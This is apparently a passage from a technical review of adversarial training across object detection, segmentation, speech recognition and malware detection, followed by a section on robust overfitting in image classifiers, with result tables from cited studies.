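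Their main proposal uses no adversarial examples. They build the detector from layers that cannot amplify a change to their input, except in the part that places the boxes. This detector also loses clean accuracy, so the loss is not peculiar to adversarial training. The more accurate of their two designs scored 65.1 on clean VOC images, 13.6 points below the ordinary SSD. Part of this gap may be because the special layers can't start from standard ImageNet weights.

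The same design did not reduce clean accuracy on two narrower datasets. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes with three classes, it scored 80.0 and an ordinary SSD scored 79.8. On LARD, where the only task is to find runways, it scored 95.4 and the ordinary SSD 95.1. Its AP50 under the attack on labels was also much higher on KITTI, at 53.8 against 22.9. This is compatible with Tsipras and colleagues' argument that the conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the data, since an easy task may have enough strong features for a detector to achieve both. But a version of FCOS built the same way lost 4 points on KITTI and almost 8 on LARD.

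Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors to resist printed patches and patterned clothing as well as faint noise. They used the robust backbone by default. Their perturbation set combines small, strong patches on each object with changes of up to 4/255 everywhere else. Doubling the patch size in training sharply reduced robustness. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object. If so, these images violate the assumption that the correct answer survives the perturbation, and a model can learn little from them.

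Adversarial training is even harder on very small datasets. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, fine-tuned a car detector on 780 aerial photographs of one street. They tried adversarial training, found it "highly unstable" with bad results in every setting, and left the results out of their tables. They had no robust backbone to start from and note that one may not be available for detection in practice. VOC has 21 times as many training images, so the ten-point loss there is probably close to the best case for teams that collect their own data.

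### Segmentation: accuracy kept by models that were not robust

The early robust segmentation models were trained on batches in which half the images were clean. Halmosi and colleagues compared them with models trained on fully adversarial batches, and their results also show how much accuracy on clean images was lost in gaining robustness. The table gives their clean-image results for PSPNet on PASCAL VOC.

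| Training | Adversarial share of each batch | Correct pixels, % | Correct foreground pixels, % | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 91.9 | 87.6 | 68.9 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 91.4 | 87.0 | 67.5 |
| PGD | Half | 91.2 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| SegPGD | Half | 88.2 | 67.3 | 51.6 |
| PGD | All | 79.3 | 40.6 | 24.3 |
| SegPGD | All | 79.1 | 38.5 | 23.3 |

Under strong attacks, the three half-clean models label almost no pixels correctly, so the first two kept their clean accuracy because they learned little robustness. Presumably, a network can fit the clean half of each batch in the ordinary way and learn to resist only the weak attack used on the other half. The two fully adversarial models have some robustness but lose much of their clean accuracy.

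The SegPGD model trained with half-clean batches lost 17 points of mIoU and was still not robust, so a drop in clean accuracy does not prove that a model has gained robustness.

Training on fully adversarial PGD batches lowers pixel accuracy by only 12.6 points, but it lowers mIoU by 44.6 points, to about a third of its original value. The drops differ because most pixels are background. Labelling every pixel as background gives 74% pixel accuracy but an mIoU of only about 3.5%, because the other 20 classes each have an IoU of zero.

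The table implies that adversarial training barely changes the model's accuracy on the background but makes it misclassify more than half of the object pixels it used to get right. If 74% of pixels are background and the adversarially trained model gets 40.6% of the rest right, its overall score of 79.3% implies about 93% accuracy on the background, about the same as the ordinary model's.

On Cityscapes, where this kind of background does not dominate, the same change cut pixel accuracy from 93.1% to 83.8% and mIoU from 66.3 to 32.7. The large amount of background in VOC therefore does not fully explain the collapse there.

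### Segmentation models that lose almost nothing

Croce and colleagues also trained on fully adversarial batches, but their models were nearly as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones. Their ordinary model, a UPerNet segmentation network with a ConvNeXt backbone, labelled 93.4% of clean VOC pixels correctly and had an mIoU of 77.2. The adversarially trained version, which used a robust backbone and five attack steps, labelled 92.7% correctly and had an mIoU of 75.2 in one of their evaluations and 75.9 in another.

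In this case, the clean loss is also small on measures other than overall pixel accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues tested two of these models and found that accuracy on foreground pixels was only 1.6 to 1.8 points lower than in ordinary models of the same design. When they averaged mIoU image by image over the foreground, which gives small objects more weight, the clean loss was about 1 to 2 points, so the weakness on small objects appears only under attack.

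Croce and colleagues trained this model with ε = 4/255, whereas the PSPNet that lost 44.6 points of mIoU was trained with about 8/255. They also used a newer architecture, a robust backbone and more attack steps. When they trained a PSPNet with a robust backbone at 4/255, its clean mIoU was 68.9. So fully adversarial training doesn't have to reduce PSPNet to 24.3, and the architecture can't be the main reason that it did. But 68.9 is still about 7 points below the 76.0 they measured for DDC-AT, a PSPNet with no robustness, so the newer design probably does help.

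The robust ConvNeXt classifier scored 72.7% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary version. Despite this eight-point gap, using it as the backbone of a segmentation model lowered pixel accuracy on VOC by less than one point.

ADE20K is a harder test than VOC, with 150 classes instead of 20, plus a background class in both. The table shows how clean accuracy depends on the backbone and the number of attack steps. All models use UPerNet with the same ConvNeXt design, and the last column is for ε = 4/255.

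| Dataset | Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean pixels, % | Clean mIoU | Pixels under attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 73.1 | 86.7 |
| VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 75.5 | 88.6 |
| VOC | Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 88.6 |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4 | 36.4 | 0.4 |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 52.2 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 |
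| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5 | 31.7 | 55.5 |

The first ADE20K model has no robustness, so it can stand in for an ordinary model, although one trained only on clean images might score higher. The most robust model scores 2.9 points lower than the first in pixel accuracy and 4.7 points lower in mIoU, a relative drop of 13% in mIoU. Robustness on VOC came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but that result does not extend to ADE20K.

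The number of classes may be part of the reason. Robust classifiers lose about twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and Faster R-CNN loses slightly more on the 80 classes of MS-COCO than on the 20 of VOC, even though the perturbation bound on MS-COCO is half as large. With more classes, more of the distinctions between them presumably depend on fine detail that a small perturbation can erase. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

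### Does the loss come from the objective or the setup?

The ADE20K models allow a fairly good test of how the backbone and the number of attack steps each affect accuracy, because the two can be changed separately. With five attack steps, replacing the ordinary backbone with a robust one raises clean mIoU by 5.6 points and robust pixel accuracy by 3.3. With the robust backbone, going from two attack steps to five raises robust pixel accuracy by 9.6 points but lowers clean mIoU by 3.0.

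A better setup improves both clean accuracy and robustness, so the part of the accuracy loss that it removes was not necessary for robustness. In detection, Li and colleagues' recipe recovered half of the loss in clean accuracy while also raising robustness. Using a stronger attack in training, by contrast, involves a real trade-off, because it raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

*FrameShield* (2025), a study of adversarial training for detecting unusual events in video, calls the drop in clean accuracy "intrinsic to robust optimization in general". Its evidence is that the same model does well on clean video when trained without perturbations. This shows that adversarial training causes the drop in that model, but not that every adversarially trained model must lose as much accuracy. Its experiment with TRADES, a loss function that balances clean accuracy against robustness, is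 more telling. Clean accuracy improved slightly, but robustness dropped noticeably on every dataset.

In visual place recognition, a related task, a better training method achieved moderate robustness with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy, but the most robust model was still the one that lost the most. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) trains models that identify where a photograph was taken by finding matching pictures in a database. The scores are the percentage of photographs for which the top match is right. After three epochs, one model, SuperVLAD, had lost 9.5 points on clean images with plain adversarial training and 2.2 with the new method. The new method's best version scored 47.3 under attack, with a clean loss of 4.6 points. Plain training eventually reached 56.1 under attack, but it had lost more than 14 clean points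 by the time it overtook the new method.

With the recipes tried so far, good training does not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy in detection or in segmentation on ADE20K. It nearly does in segmentation on VOC, but only at a perturbation bound of 4/255. Croce and colleagues did not train at 8/255, where Halmosi and colleagues saw the large losses. Training one architecture from one robust backbone at several bounds, and reporting mIoU for each, would show how much of the difference is due to the bound. Nobody appears to have published that experiment.

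## Clean accuracy in speech and malware detection

Adversarial training nearly always lowers an image classifier's clean accuracy, but speech recognisers and malware detectors sometimes keep theirs or improve. In speech, the improvements come from mixing mildly altered recordings into ordinary training, and training on stronger attacks lowers accuracy. In malware detection, some deep networks become more robust with almost no measured loss of clean accuracy, while simpler models can lose a lot. False alarms can also rise while accuracy stays steady.

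### Speech recognisers that improved

Adversarial training clearly improved speech recognition in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018). After each ordinary training batch, the recogniser trained on an FGSM-altered copy of it. The table gives word error rates on Aurora-4, a test set of Wall Street Journal sentences with and without added noise.

| Test recordings | Sentences | Ordinary training, % | With FGSM examples, % |
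|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 330 | 3.21 | 3.51 |
| Noisy | 1,980 | 6.08 | 5.84 |
| Quiet, different microphone | 330 | 6.41 | 5.79 |
| Noisy, different microphone | 1,980 | 18.11 | 14.75 |
| All | 4,620 | 11.05 | 9.49 |

Speech researchers often use "clean" to mean free of background noise, but all of these recordings are clean in the sense used for images, because no attacker altered them. The recogniser improved by 14% overall. It got 9% worse on noise-free speech from the main microphone, which makes up only a fourteenth of the test and so barely affects the average.

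The researchers chose the perturbation bound, ε, in a way that made a large loss of clean accuracy unlikely. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the lowest error rate on ordinary development recordings. If large values had raised the error rate, they would have picked a small one. For image classifiers, researchers usually set ε according to what an attacker might do and accept the resulting clean accuracy.

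This is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training data so that a model copes better with variety. In a second experiment, though, most of the benefit came from choosing a harmful direction for the changes. A model trained on quiet recordings guided the training of another model on noisy versions of the same sentences. The average error rate was 9.70% without altered copies, 9.48% with random changes of the same size and 8.50% with FGSM changes.

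Training with ordinary noise can have a similar effect on clean accuracy. Pizzi and colleagues trained four kinds of speech recogniser with noise. Two of them made fewer errors on noisy speech, with error rates falling by 7 to 8 percentage points, but more errors on unaltered speech, where the rate rose from 8.2% to 8.6% in one and from 9.2% to 10.0% in the other. The remaining two improved on both kinds of speech. The test set had only 300 recordings, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

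Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) also reported a gain in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*. Their best model had a word error rate of 16.5% on recorded talks, 1.8 points below the baseline. The comparison is seriously flawed because their model had 14 million parameters and the baseline, from a public toolkit, had 50 million. They didn't train the smaller model without adversarial examples, so the gain may come from its size or from other differences in training.

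The researchers also trained their recogniser on very few adversarial examples, about one for every 40 ordinary ones over the whole run. They trained it normally for five epochs, then added altered copies with a probability of 5% for the next five. They used a single attack step and drew ε at random between 0 and 0.3.

The model became more resistant to similar single-step attacks. When both models used the same settings to produce transcripts, its error rate under attack was 58.6%, compared with 89.9% for the baseline. It was also about 2.5 points better than the baseline on speech with added white noise, whether faint or loud. Its advantage on the original recordings was similar, at 2.1 points, so the smaller model may simply have been the better recogniser.

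### Speech models trained with PGD

Training with PGD is a better test of whether robustness reduces accuracy in speech, because PGD searches more thoroughly for the most damaging change to the input. Huq and colleagues used it in 2023, with a very small bound on changes to the spectrogram. The effect on clean-speech accuracy depends on whether one counts words or characters.

| Training | Word error rate, % | Character error rate, % |
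|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8 | 11.3 |
| FGSM | 33.7 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 33.2 | 10.6 |
| mixPGD | 29.0 | 9.3 |

PGD training raised the word error rate by more than four points but slightly lowered the character error rate. This can happen when the mistakes are spread over more words. In a transcript of 20 five-letter words, a recogniser that gets 12 letters wrong, all within four words, has a character error rate of 12% and a word error rate of 20%. One that gets only 10 letters wrong, each in a different word, has a character error rate of 10% and a word error rate of 50%.

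Huq and colleagues used a simple decoder that picks the most likely character at each moment and has no language model to correct spelling. A better decoder might fix many of the isolated mistakes, which would reduce the loss in word accuracy. Their recogniser is also weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for a better one.

The last row shows that plain PGD training lost more accuracy than necessary. The mixPGD attack is designed to increase both the usual loss and the difference between the model's outputs on the altered and original recordings. Training on these examples left the word error rate on clean speech almost unchanged. Under a 100-step attack, the error rate was 35.4%, compared with 41.0% for plain PGD training. MixPGD training therefore improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain PGD training, as a robust backbone did in object detection.

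Speaker recognition, in which a model identifies who is talking, shows a more consistent loss of clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), a model lost clean accuracy even though it trained on ordinary recordings as well as ones altered with ten-step PGD, which changed the sound itself by up to 0.002 per sample. Training with FGSM, a weaker attack, lowered clean accuracy more. Mixing in clean data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy.

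The size of the perturbation also affects clean accuracy. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* found that training with large perturbation bounds ruined performance on clean speech. Drawing the bound at random for each example made the system slightly better on clean speech than one always trained at the largest bound, and almost as robust.

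With FGSM and a very large bound of 0.1, the speaker-recognition system did better on attacked recordings than on ordinary ones. A possible cause is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its single step, and the resulting change can be so predictable that the model learns to infer the label from it. To avoid this, Kürzinger and colleagues computed their attacks from the model's own transcript instead of the correct one.

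The speech results fit the image results fairly well. Training with small perturbations chosen to improve ordinary performance tends to work, while training with perturbations large enough to stop an attacker usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Nobody appears to have tested one modern recogniser across this range by raising the bound in steps, so the point at which the gain turns into a loss is unknown.

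### Android malware: deep networks and linear models

The best evidence on malware comes from Rubik, the Android study by Bostani and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps. PGD and JSMA may produce apps that could not exist, while PK-Greedy makes only realistic changes. The bound is the maximum number of features each attack may change.

| Model | Features | Bound | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
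|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | DREBIN | 50 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear model | DREBIN | 100 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree | DREBIN | 70 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Deep network | RAMDA | 90 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear model | RAMDA | 25 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree | RAMDA | 75 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

The deep networks lose at most 1.5 points. Their largest gain, 0.8 points, is small enough to be chance. With PGD, the linear models lose 13.5 points on DREBIN features and 19.5 on RAMDA features. The different bounds don't explain these larger losses, because the linear model on RAMDA features has the smallest bound in the table and the largest loss.

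Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples make malware harder to distinguish from harmless apps. The model then adapts to regions of the feature space that no real app can reach, so it makes more mistakes on real apps.

For example, an Android app needs permission to use the camera, but a feature-space attack can delete the permission and leave the camera call in place. A linear model has one weight for each feature, so adjusting the permission's weight to handle this impossible app also changes the score of every real app that has the permission. A deep network can instead learn a separate response to the impossible combination. This would explain why unrealistic examples hurt the linear models and hardly affect the deep ones.

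The explanation is plausible, but the table alone doesn't prove it, because a model can also keep its accuracy by learning very little robustness. That happened to the segmentation models trained on half-clean batches, and it seems to have happened here. Training the linear DREBIN model with EvadeDroid, the other realistic attack, left its F1 score at 85.5 but improved its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by only 0.5 points. PGD training reduced the accuracy of the same kind of model much more but could recover over 60% of the possible gain in robustness.

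The linear model on RAMDA features is better evidence for training on realistic examples. EvadeDroid training raised its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by 31.7 points and left its F1 score almost unchanged at 71.2. PGD training with the same bound cut the F1 score to 51.0. The PGD models were probably more robust, though, since similar models trained with slightly smaller bounds had high robust accuracy. Some of that robustness may have predated the training.

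The deep network on DREBIN features is the strongest case of robustness without a loss in clean performance. JSMA training protected it well against both realistic attacks, and its F1 score stayed at about 89. JSMA's examples are unrealistic, so the training examples didn't need to be realistic to get this result.

Bostani and colleagues also varied the share of malware that they altered during training from 10% to 100%, changing at most 50 features in each sample. The deep networks kept nearly all their clean performance and often became more robust as the share rose. The linear models also became more robust, but their F1 scores fell markedly. Bostani and colleagues therefore advise against altering all the malware when training a linear model.

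### More false alarms at the same accuracy

Accuracy and F1 each combine false positives and false negatives, and adversarial training can reduce one while increasing the other. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found this in 2018 in Windows malware detectors they trained on altered malware and unaltered harmless files. They concluded that all the adversarially trained models had accuracy comparable to the ordinary one's.

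Their training attacks differ in how they turn gradients into added features. Two take small steps and round to 0 or 1, with either a fixed or a random cut-off. The other two add features directly, either one or several at a time. The last column gives the share of malware that evaded each model under the most successful of five attacks.

| Training attack | Accuracy, % | Harmless files flagged, % | Malware missed, % | Worst evasion rate, % |
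|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 99.7 |
| Small steps, fixed cut-off | 92.0 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 99.2 |
| Small steps, random cut-off | 91.3 | 11.8 | 5.7 | 35.0 |
| Several features at a time | 92.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
| One feature at a time | 91.6 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 99.5 |

The most robust model's false alarm rate on harmless files is 3.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's. Its accuracy is only 0.6 points lower because it also misses less malware, and the test set has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. In a more realistic mix of 100,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious, the robust model would catch 24 more malicious files but raise about 3,560 more false alarms.

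Al-Dujaili and colleagues explain that the attack makes malware look more like harmless software. Since the model must still classify the altered files as malicious, it becomes more likely to flag harmless files that resemble them.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker can only add features, and that all malware encrypts files but only 5% of harmless programs do. Four in five of those harmless programs can also print, compared with 3% of malware. A detector that flags programs that encrypt but can't print catches 97% of malware and flags only 1% of harmless programs. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracy is 98%.

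An attacker can defeat this detector by adding a printing function to every malicious program. A robust detector has to ignore printing and flag everything that encrypts. It catches all the malware, and its accuracy is still 97.5%, but it flags five times as many harmless programs. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness reduces accuracy because the attacker can reverse the weak features. An attacker who can only add features can fake evidence that a program is harmless, so a robust detector has to ignore some of that evidence.

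The rise in false alarms in the table may be reversible. Raising the threshold for calling a file malicious would reduce false alarms but let more malware through, and the robust model might then match the ordinary one. Al-Dujaili and colleagues didn't report how much malware the models catch at the same false alarm rate, which is the comparison needed to settle this.

The false positive rate can also fall. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried a training method from Grosse and colleagues in which the attack raises the model's "harmless" output instead of its loss. The model flagged only 4.3% of harmless files but missed 14.0% of malware. But Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, write that when Grosse and colleagues adversarially trained an Android detector, its false positive rate rose to 67%. They also cite a PDF detector whose rate rose to as much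 as 85%. The effect evidently depends heavily on the data and the training details.

Chen and colleagues kept false alarms down by limiting the changes their detector had to resist. A PDF file has a tree structure, and they trained the detector to withstand inserting or deleting a few of the tree's main branches. They trained on an upper limit on the loss over all the allowed changes instead of running an attack. The detector had an accuracy of 99.74% and a false positive rate of 0.56%. On average over three types of change, they could prove for 92% of the malicious test files that no allowed change would evade detection. But the best ordinary PDF detectors flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, so this detector still raises several times as many false alarms.

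### Working programs can also ruin a detector

Lucas and colleagues compared their Windows detectors at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1%, so a drop in the share of malware caught means the detector has become worse at telling malware from benign files, not that its threshold has shifted. The original detector caught 96.1% of malware. The table gives the share caught at three points during adversarial training. The first two rows average several versions of each attack.

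| Training attack | After 10,000 batches, % | After 25,000, % | After 55,000, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions replaced | 92.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Code moved | 89.8 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Bytes added at the end, up to 1% of the file | 84.4 | 87.0 | 90.1 |
| All three attacks | 83.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 |

In every row, detection drops early and then recovers, although it never quite reaches the original level. Most of the robustness is gained within the first 10,000 batches, so someone who stopped training there would have overestimated the loss in detection. Detection rates were still rising when training stopped.

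Adding more bytes had a far worse effect. When training included files with 3% and 5% more bytes, the share of malware caught fell from 96% to 17%, and the detector became easier to attack than before any adversarial training. The altered files all still worked as programs and the network was deep, so neither realistic examples nor a flexible model is always enough to protect clean accuracy.

How freely the attacker can change the file within a given budget explains these results better than how realistic the attack is. With a budget of 1% of the file, detection was 95.5% with the attack that moves code, which has a limited choice of bytes because it fills the gaps it creates with instructions that do nothing. Detection was 90.1% with the attack that adds bytes of any value at the end of the file, and 86% with Greedy-training, which can overwrite any byte in the file.

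In a related explanation, Lucas and colleagues say that detection suffers most when the altered files differ most from ordinary ones. The budget matters much less when the choice of bytes is limited. For the attack that moves code, raising the budget from 1% to 5% lowered detection by only half a point.

Training on broken programs doesn't have to hurt detection either. The best GreedyBlock detector trained on them and still caught 96% of malware, though the smaller share of altered files in its training data may have mattered more than whether those files could run.

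### A small gain for an antivirus model

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, report a slight improvement in clean accuracy for a malware detector from a commercial antivirus product. The detector classifies a program using a report of what the program did while running in an isolated test environment. Their method, AutoRobust, trains a second program by trial and error to edit these reports until the detector classifies them as harmless. It can only make changes that a working program could cause, such as using a different file name. AutoRobust then trains the detector on the original and edited reports together, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

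The success rate of an attack allowed up to 1,000 changes fell from 73.8% to 0%, and clean accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.1%. When the model also had to name the malware family, clean accuracy stayed at 98.8%.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds of training helped, and that the edited reports discouraged the model from relying on accidental details. The first explanation may be enough on its own. Gradient-based adversarial training for the same task also raised accuracy to 99.1%, but the attack still succeeded 72.2% of the time, so the gain didn't depend on the model becoming robust. The researchers didn't run the obvious check of giving the original model 15 more rounds of ordinary training. The gain of a tenth of a point is also very small, equal to 26 files even across the whole dataset of 26,200.

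The task was also fairly easy, since all the malware came from three families. In an easy task, the evidence that an attacker can't change may be enough to keep clean accuracy high, as seemed to happen with the driving and runway datasets for one design of object detector. Clean accuracy still dropped during some training runs in the version with malware families, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues partly blame on the balance of original and edited reports. Adjusting that balance made the drop much smaller.

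### What predicts a loss of clean accuracy

Realism in the training examples is the least reliable of the proposed predictors of clean accuracy. Training on realistic examples preserved the clean accuracy of the linear Android models, although some of those models gained almost no robustness. Realistic examples with too many added bytes ruined a Windows detector's clean accuracy, and a deep network using DREBIN features lost no accuracy when trained on unrealistic examples. Restricting training to realistic changes seems to help mainly by limiting how far the altered examples can move from ordinary ones.

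Model flexibility is a better predictor, at least for Android malware, where the contrast between deep and linear models holds for both sets of features. The share of altered data matters more when the model is inflexible, but the size of the changes the training attack can make seems to matter in every case. In speech, small perturbations helped clean accuracy while larger ones hurt it, and the order of the Windows results at a 1% budget fits this pattern. A flexible model can train on larger changes before its clean accuracy falls, but the Windows detector shows that there is a limit.

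Some metrics can hide a loss of accuracy. The deep Android networks are the best evidence in any of the four tasks that a model can gain robustness without losing accuracy, but their F1 scores don't show how well they would perform if they were allowed to flag only one harmless app in a thousand. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' most robust model also looked almost unchanged until they counted its false alarms separately.

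## Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test data late in training, is common in adversarially trained image classifiers. It is hard to tell whether it also happens in other tasks, because most experiments on them trained too briefly or measured only the finished model. The most informative evidence comes from segmentation, where much longer training helped on one dataset and gave mixed results on another.

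### The decline in image classifiers

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with ten-step PGD and ε = 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut, then fell for the rest of the run to 48.6%.

The table gives their PGD results on four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs.

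| Dataset | Norm and bound | Robust accuracy, best, % | Robust accuracy, end, % | Clean accuracy, best, % | Clean accuracy, end, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Max norm, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Max norm, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | Max norm, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
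| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, bound reported inconsistently | 37.0 | 5.2 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

On the small datasets, clean accuracy mostly rises slightly while robust accuracy falls, so someone who monitored only clean accuracy would miss the problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) finds the same pattern in individual test images. Images that lose robustness between the best and last checkpoints are still classified correctly when not attacked.

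The ImageNet drops are the largest but also the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training classifiers that others had released, and the results varied widely from epoch to epoch. Clean accuracy also fell by 13 to 23 points, so the problem was not limited to robustness.

Robust overfitting can occur without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a lower rate, the decline began before any cut, and in the ℓ2 run it began after only nine epochs. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the rate gradually. The curves were smoother but still declined, and the best checkpoints were worse than with a sudden cut.

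### Why early stopping matched later methods

Early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one, erased the apparent advantage of TRADES, which researchers then considered a substantial improvement on PGD training. The published robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, from a checkpoint soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network and test attack. The earlier comparison had used an early checkpoint for TRADES but a fully trained model for PGD.

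Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can inflate that score, but it made little difference here. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint.

The usual remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 51.2% when random patches of each image were covered, 50.9% when pairs of images were blended, and 44.8% when large weights were penalised. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness declined just as clearly during training. Only extra data beat early stopping alone. With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%, but accuracy fluctuated so much late in training that it still mattered when training stopped.

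### Hard examples and easy ones

One explanation is that the hardest training images cause robust overfitting. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. They then trained classifiers for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random images. Robust test accuracy declined with the random images but not with the easiest ones, and training on the hardest ones failed altogether.

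They also divided the full training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group during training. The network fitted the easy images early. Its loss on the hardest groups fell fastest late in training, when robust test accuracy was falling. Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabelled, so fitting them may require the network to memorise accidental details.

Yu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since removing examples with a small loss eliminated robust overfitting and removing those with a large loss did not. But they measured each example's current loss, not its average over training. An image can be hard for 100 epochs and have a small loss at epoch 150 because the network has memorised it. Most of the damage in their experiments came from examples whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell, which fits this explanation.

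The two results still don't fully agree. Yu and colleagues removed the large-loss examples at about epoch 100, before the network could have memorised them, and robust accuracy declined anyway. Removing them should have helped if hard images were the whole cause.

### Labels that no longer fit

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to incorrect labels. An attack can make a picture of a cat look a little like a dog, but training still treats it as certainly a cat. If an ideal judge would call such altered pictures cats only 90% of the time, labelling them all as cats has the same effect as getting 10% of the labels wrong.

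Wrong labels harm robustness more than they harm ordinary accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) deliberately added wrong labels and found that errors under attack rose sharply, while errors on clean images rose much more slowly.

Dong and colleagues have three kinds of evidence for their account:

- They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with a strong attack, and then trained on them in the ordinary way. Test accuracy still peaked and declined. It didn't decline when they added random noise instead, even with a bound of 80/255, and random noise doesn't push a picture towards another class.
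- The decline disappeared when ε was small, or when they kept only images that a group of models classified confidently.
- They replaced the fixed labels with a blend of those labels and the probabilities from an earlier robust model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 then slipped only from 49.1% to 48.8%, compared with 47.4% to 41.4% in normal adversarial training.

The first experiment is the most convincing because it separates harmful changes from even larger random ones. The third can't distinguish between the explanations because softer labels also stop a network from fitting hard images exactly, so Liu and colleagues would expect them to work too.

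Dong and colleagues also trained for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. In a large network, robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network kept getting worse after its peak, and a small one improved throughout. Robust overfitting may therefore be temporary in large networks, although few people would train long enough to get past it.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) looks for the cause of robust overfitting in the features that networks learn for each class. Its CIFAR-10 runs confirm that the decline is worse at larger bounds, but they also show a milder decline at 2/255, whereas Yu and colleagues saw none at small bounds.

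### Overfitting without noise

Donhauser and colleagues proved that robust overfitting can occur without wrong labels. In their regression problem, every training label is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs. They compared a linear model that fits all the training examples exactly with one trained with a penalty on large weights, which fits them less closely. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty.

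The learned weights can be wrong in two ways. They can have the wrong size along the direction of the true weights, which gives a squared error A. They can also include a part at right angles to the true weights, which gives a squared error B. The ordinary test error is A + B. If an attacker can move the input by up to ε in directions that don't affect the true answer, the error becomes

$$A + (1+\epsilon^2)B + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\,B\,(A+B)}$$

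The attacker gains only from B. Suppose A and B are both 0.25 when the model fits the data exactly, and the penalty changes A to 0.30 and B to 0.21. The penalty then raises the ordinary error slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but with ε = 0.4 it lowers the error under attack from 0.77 to 0.75.

This model trains on unaltered inputs, but Donhauser and colleagues also studied adversarially trained linear classifiers. With ordinary attacks at ε = 0.1, about 8% of the altered examples crossed the true boundary between classes and so had the wrong label. They then restricted the attack so that no example could cross it. Robust overfitting still occurred, and the error under attack was about the same.

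For the classifiers, they conjecture that keeping a safe distance from every altered training example forces a classifier to spread its weight over many inputs, which helps an attacker who can change every input a little. Label noise may still be the main cause in deep image classifiers, but these results show that removing it wouldn't necessarily prevent robust overfitting.

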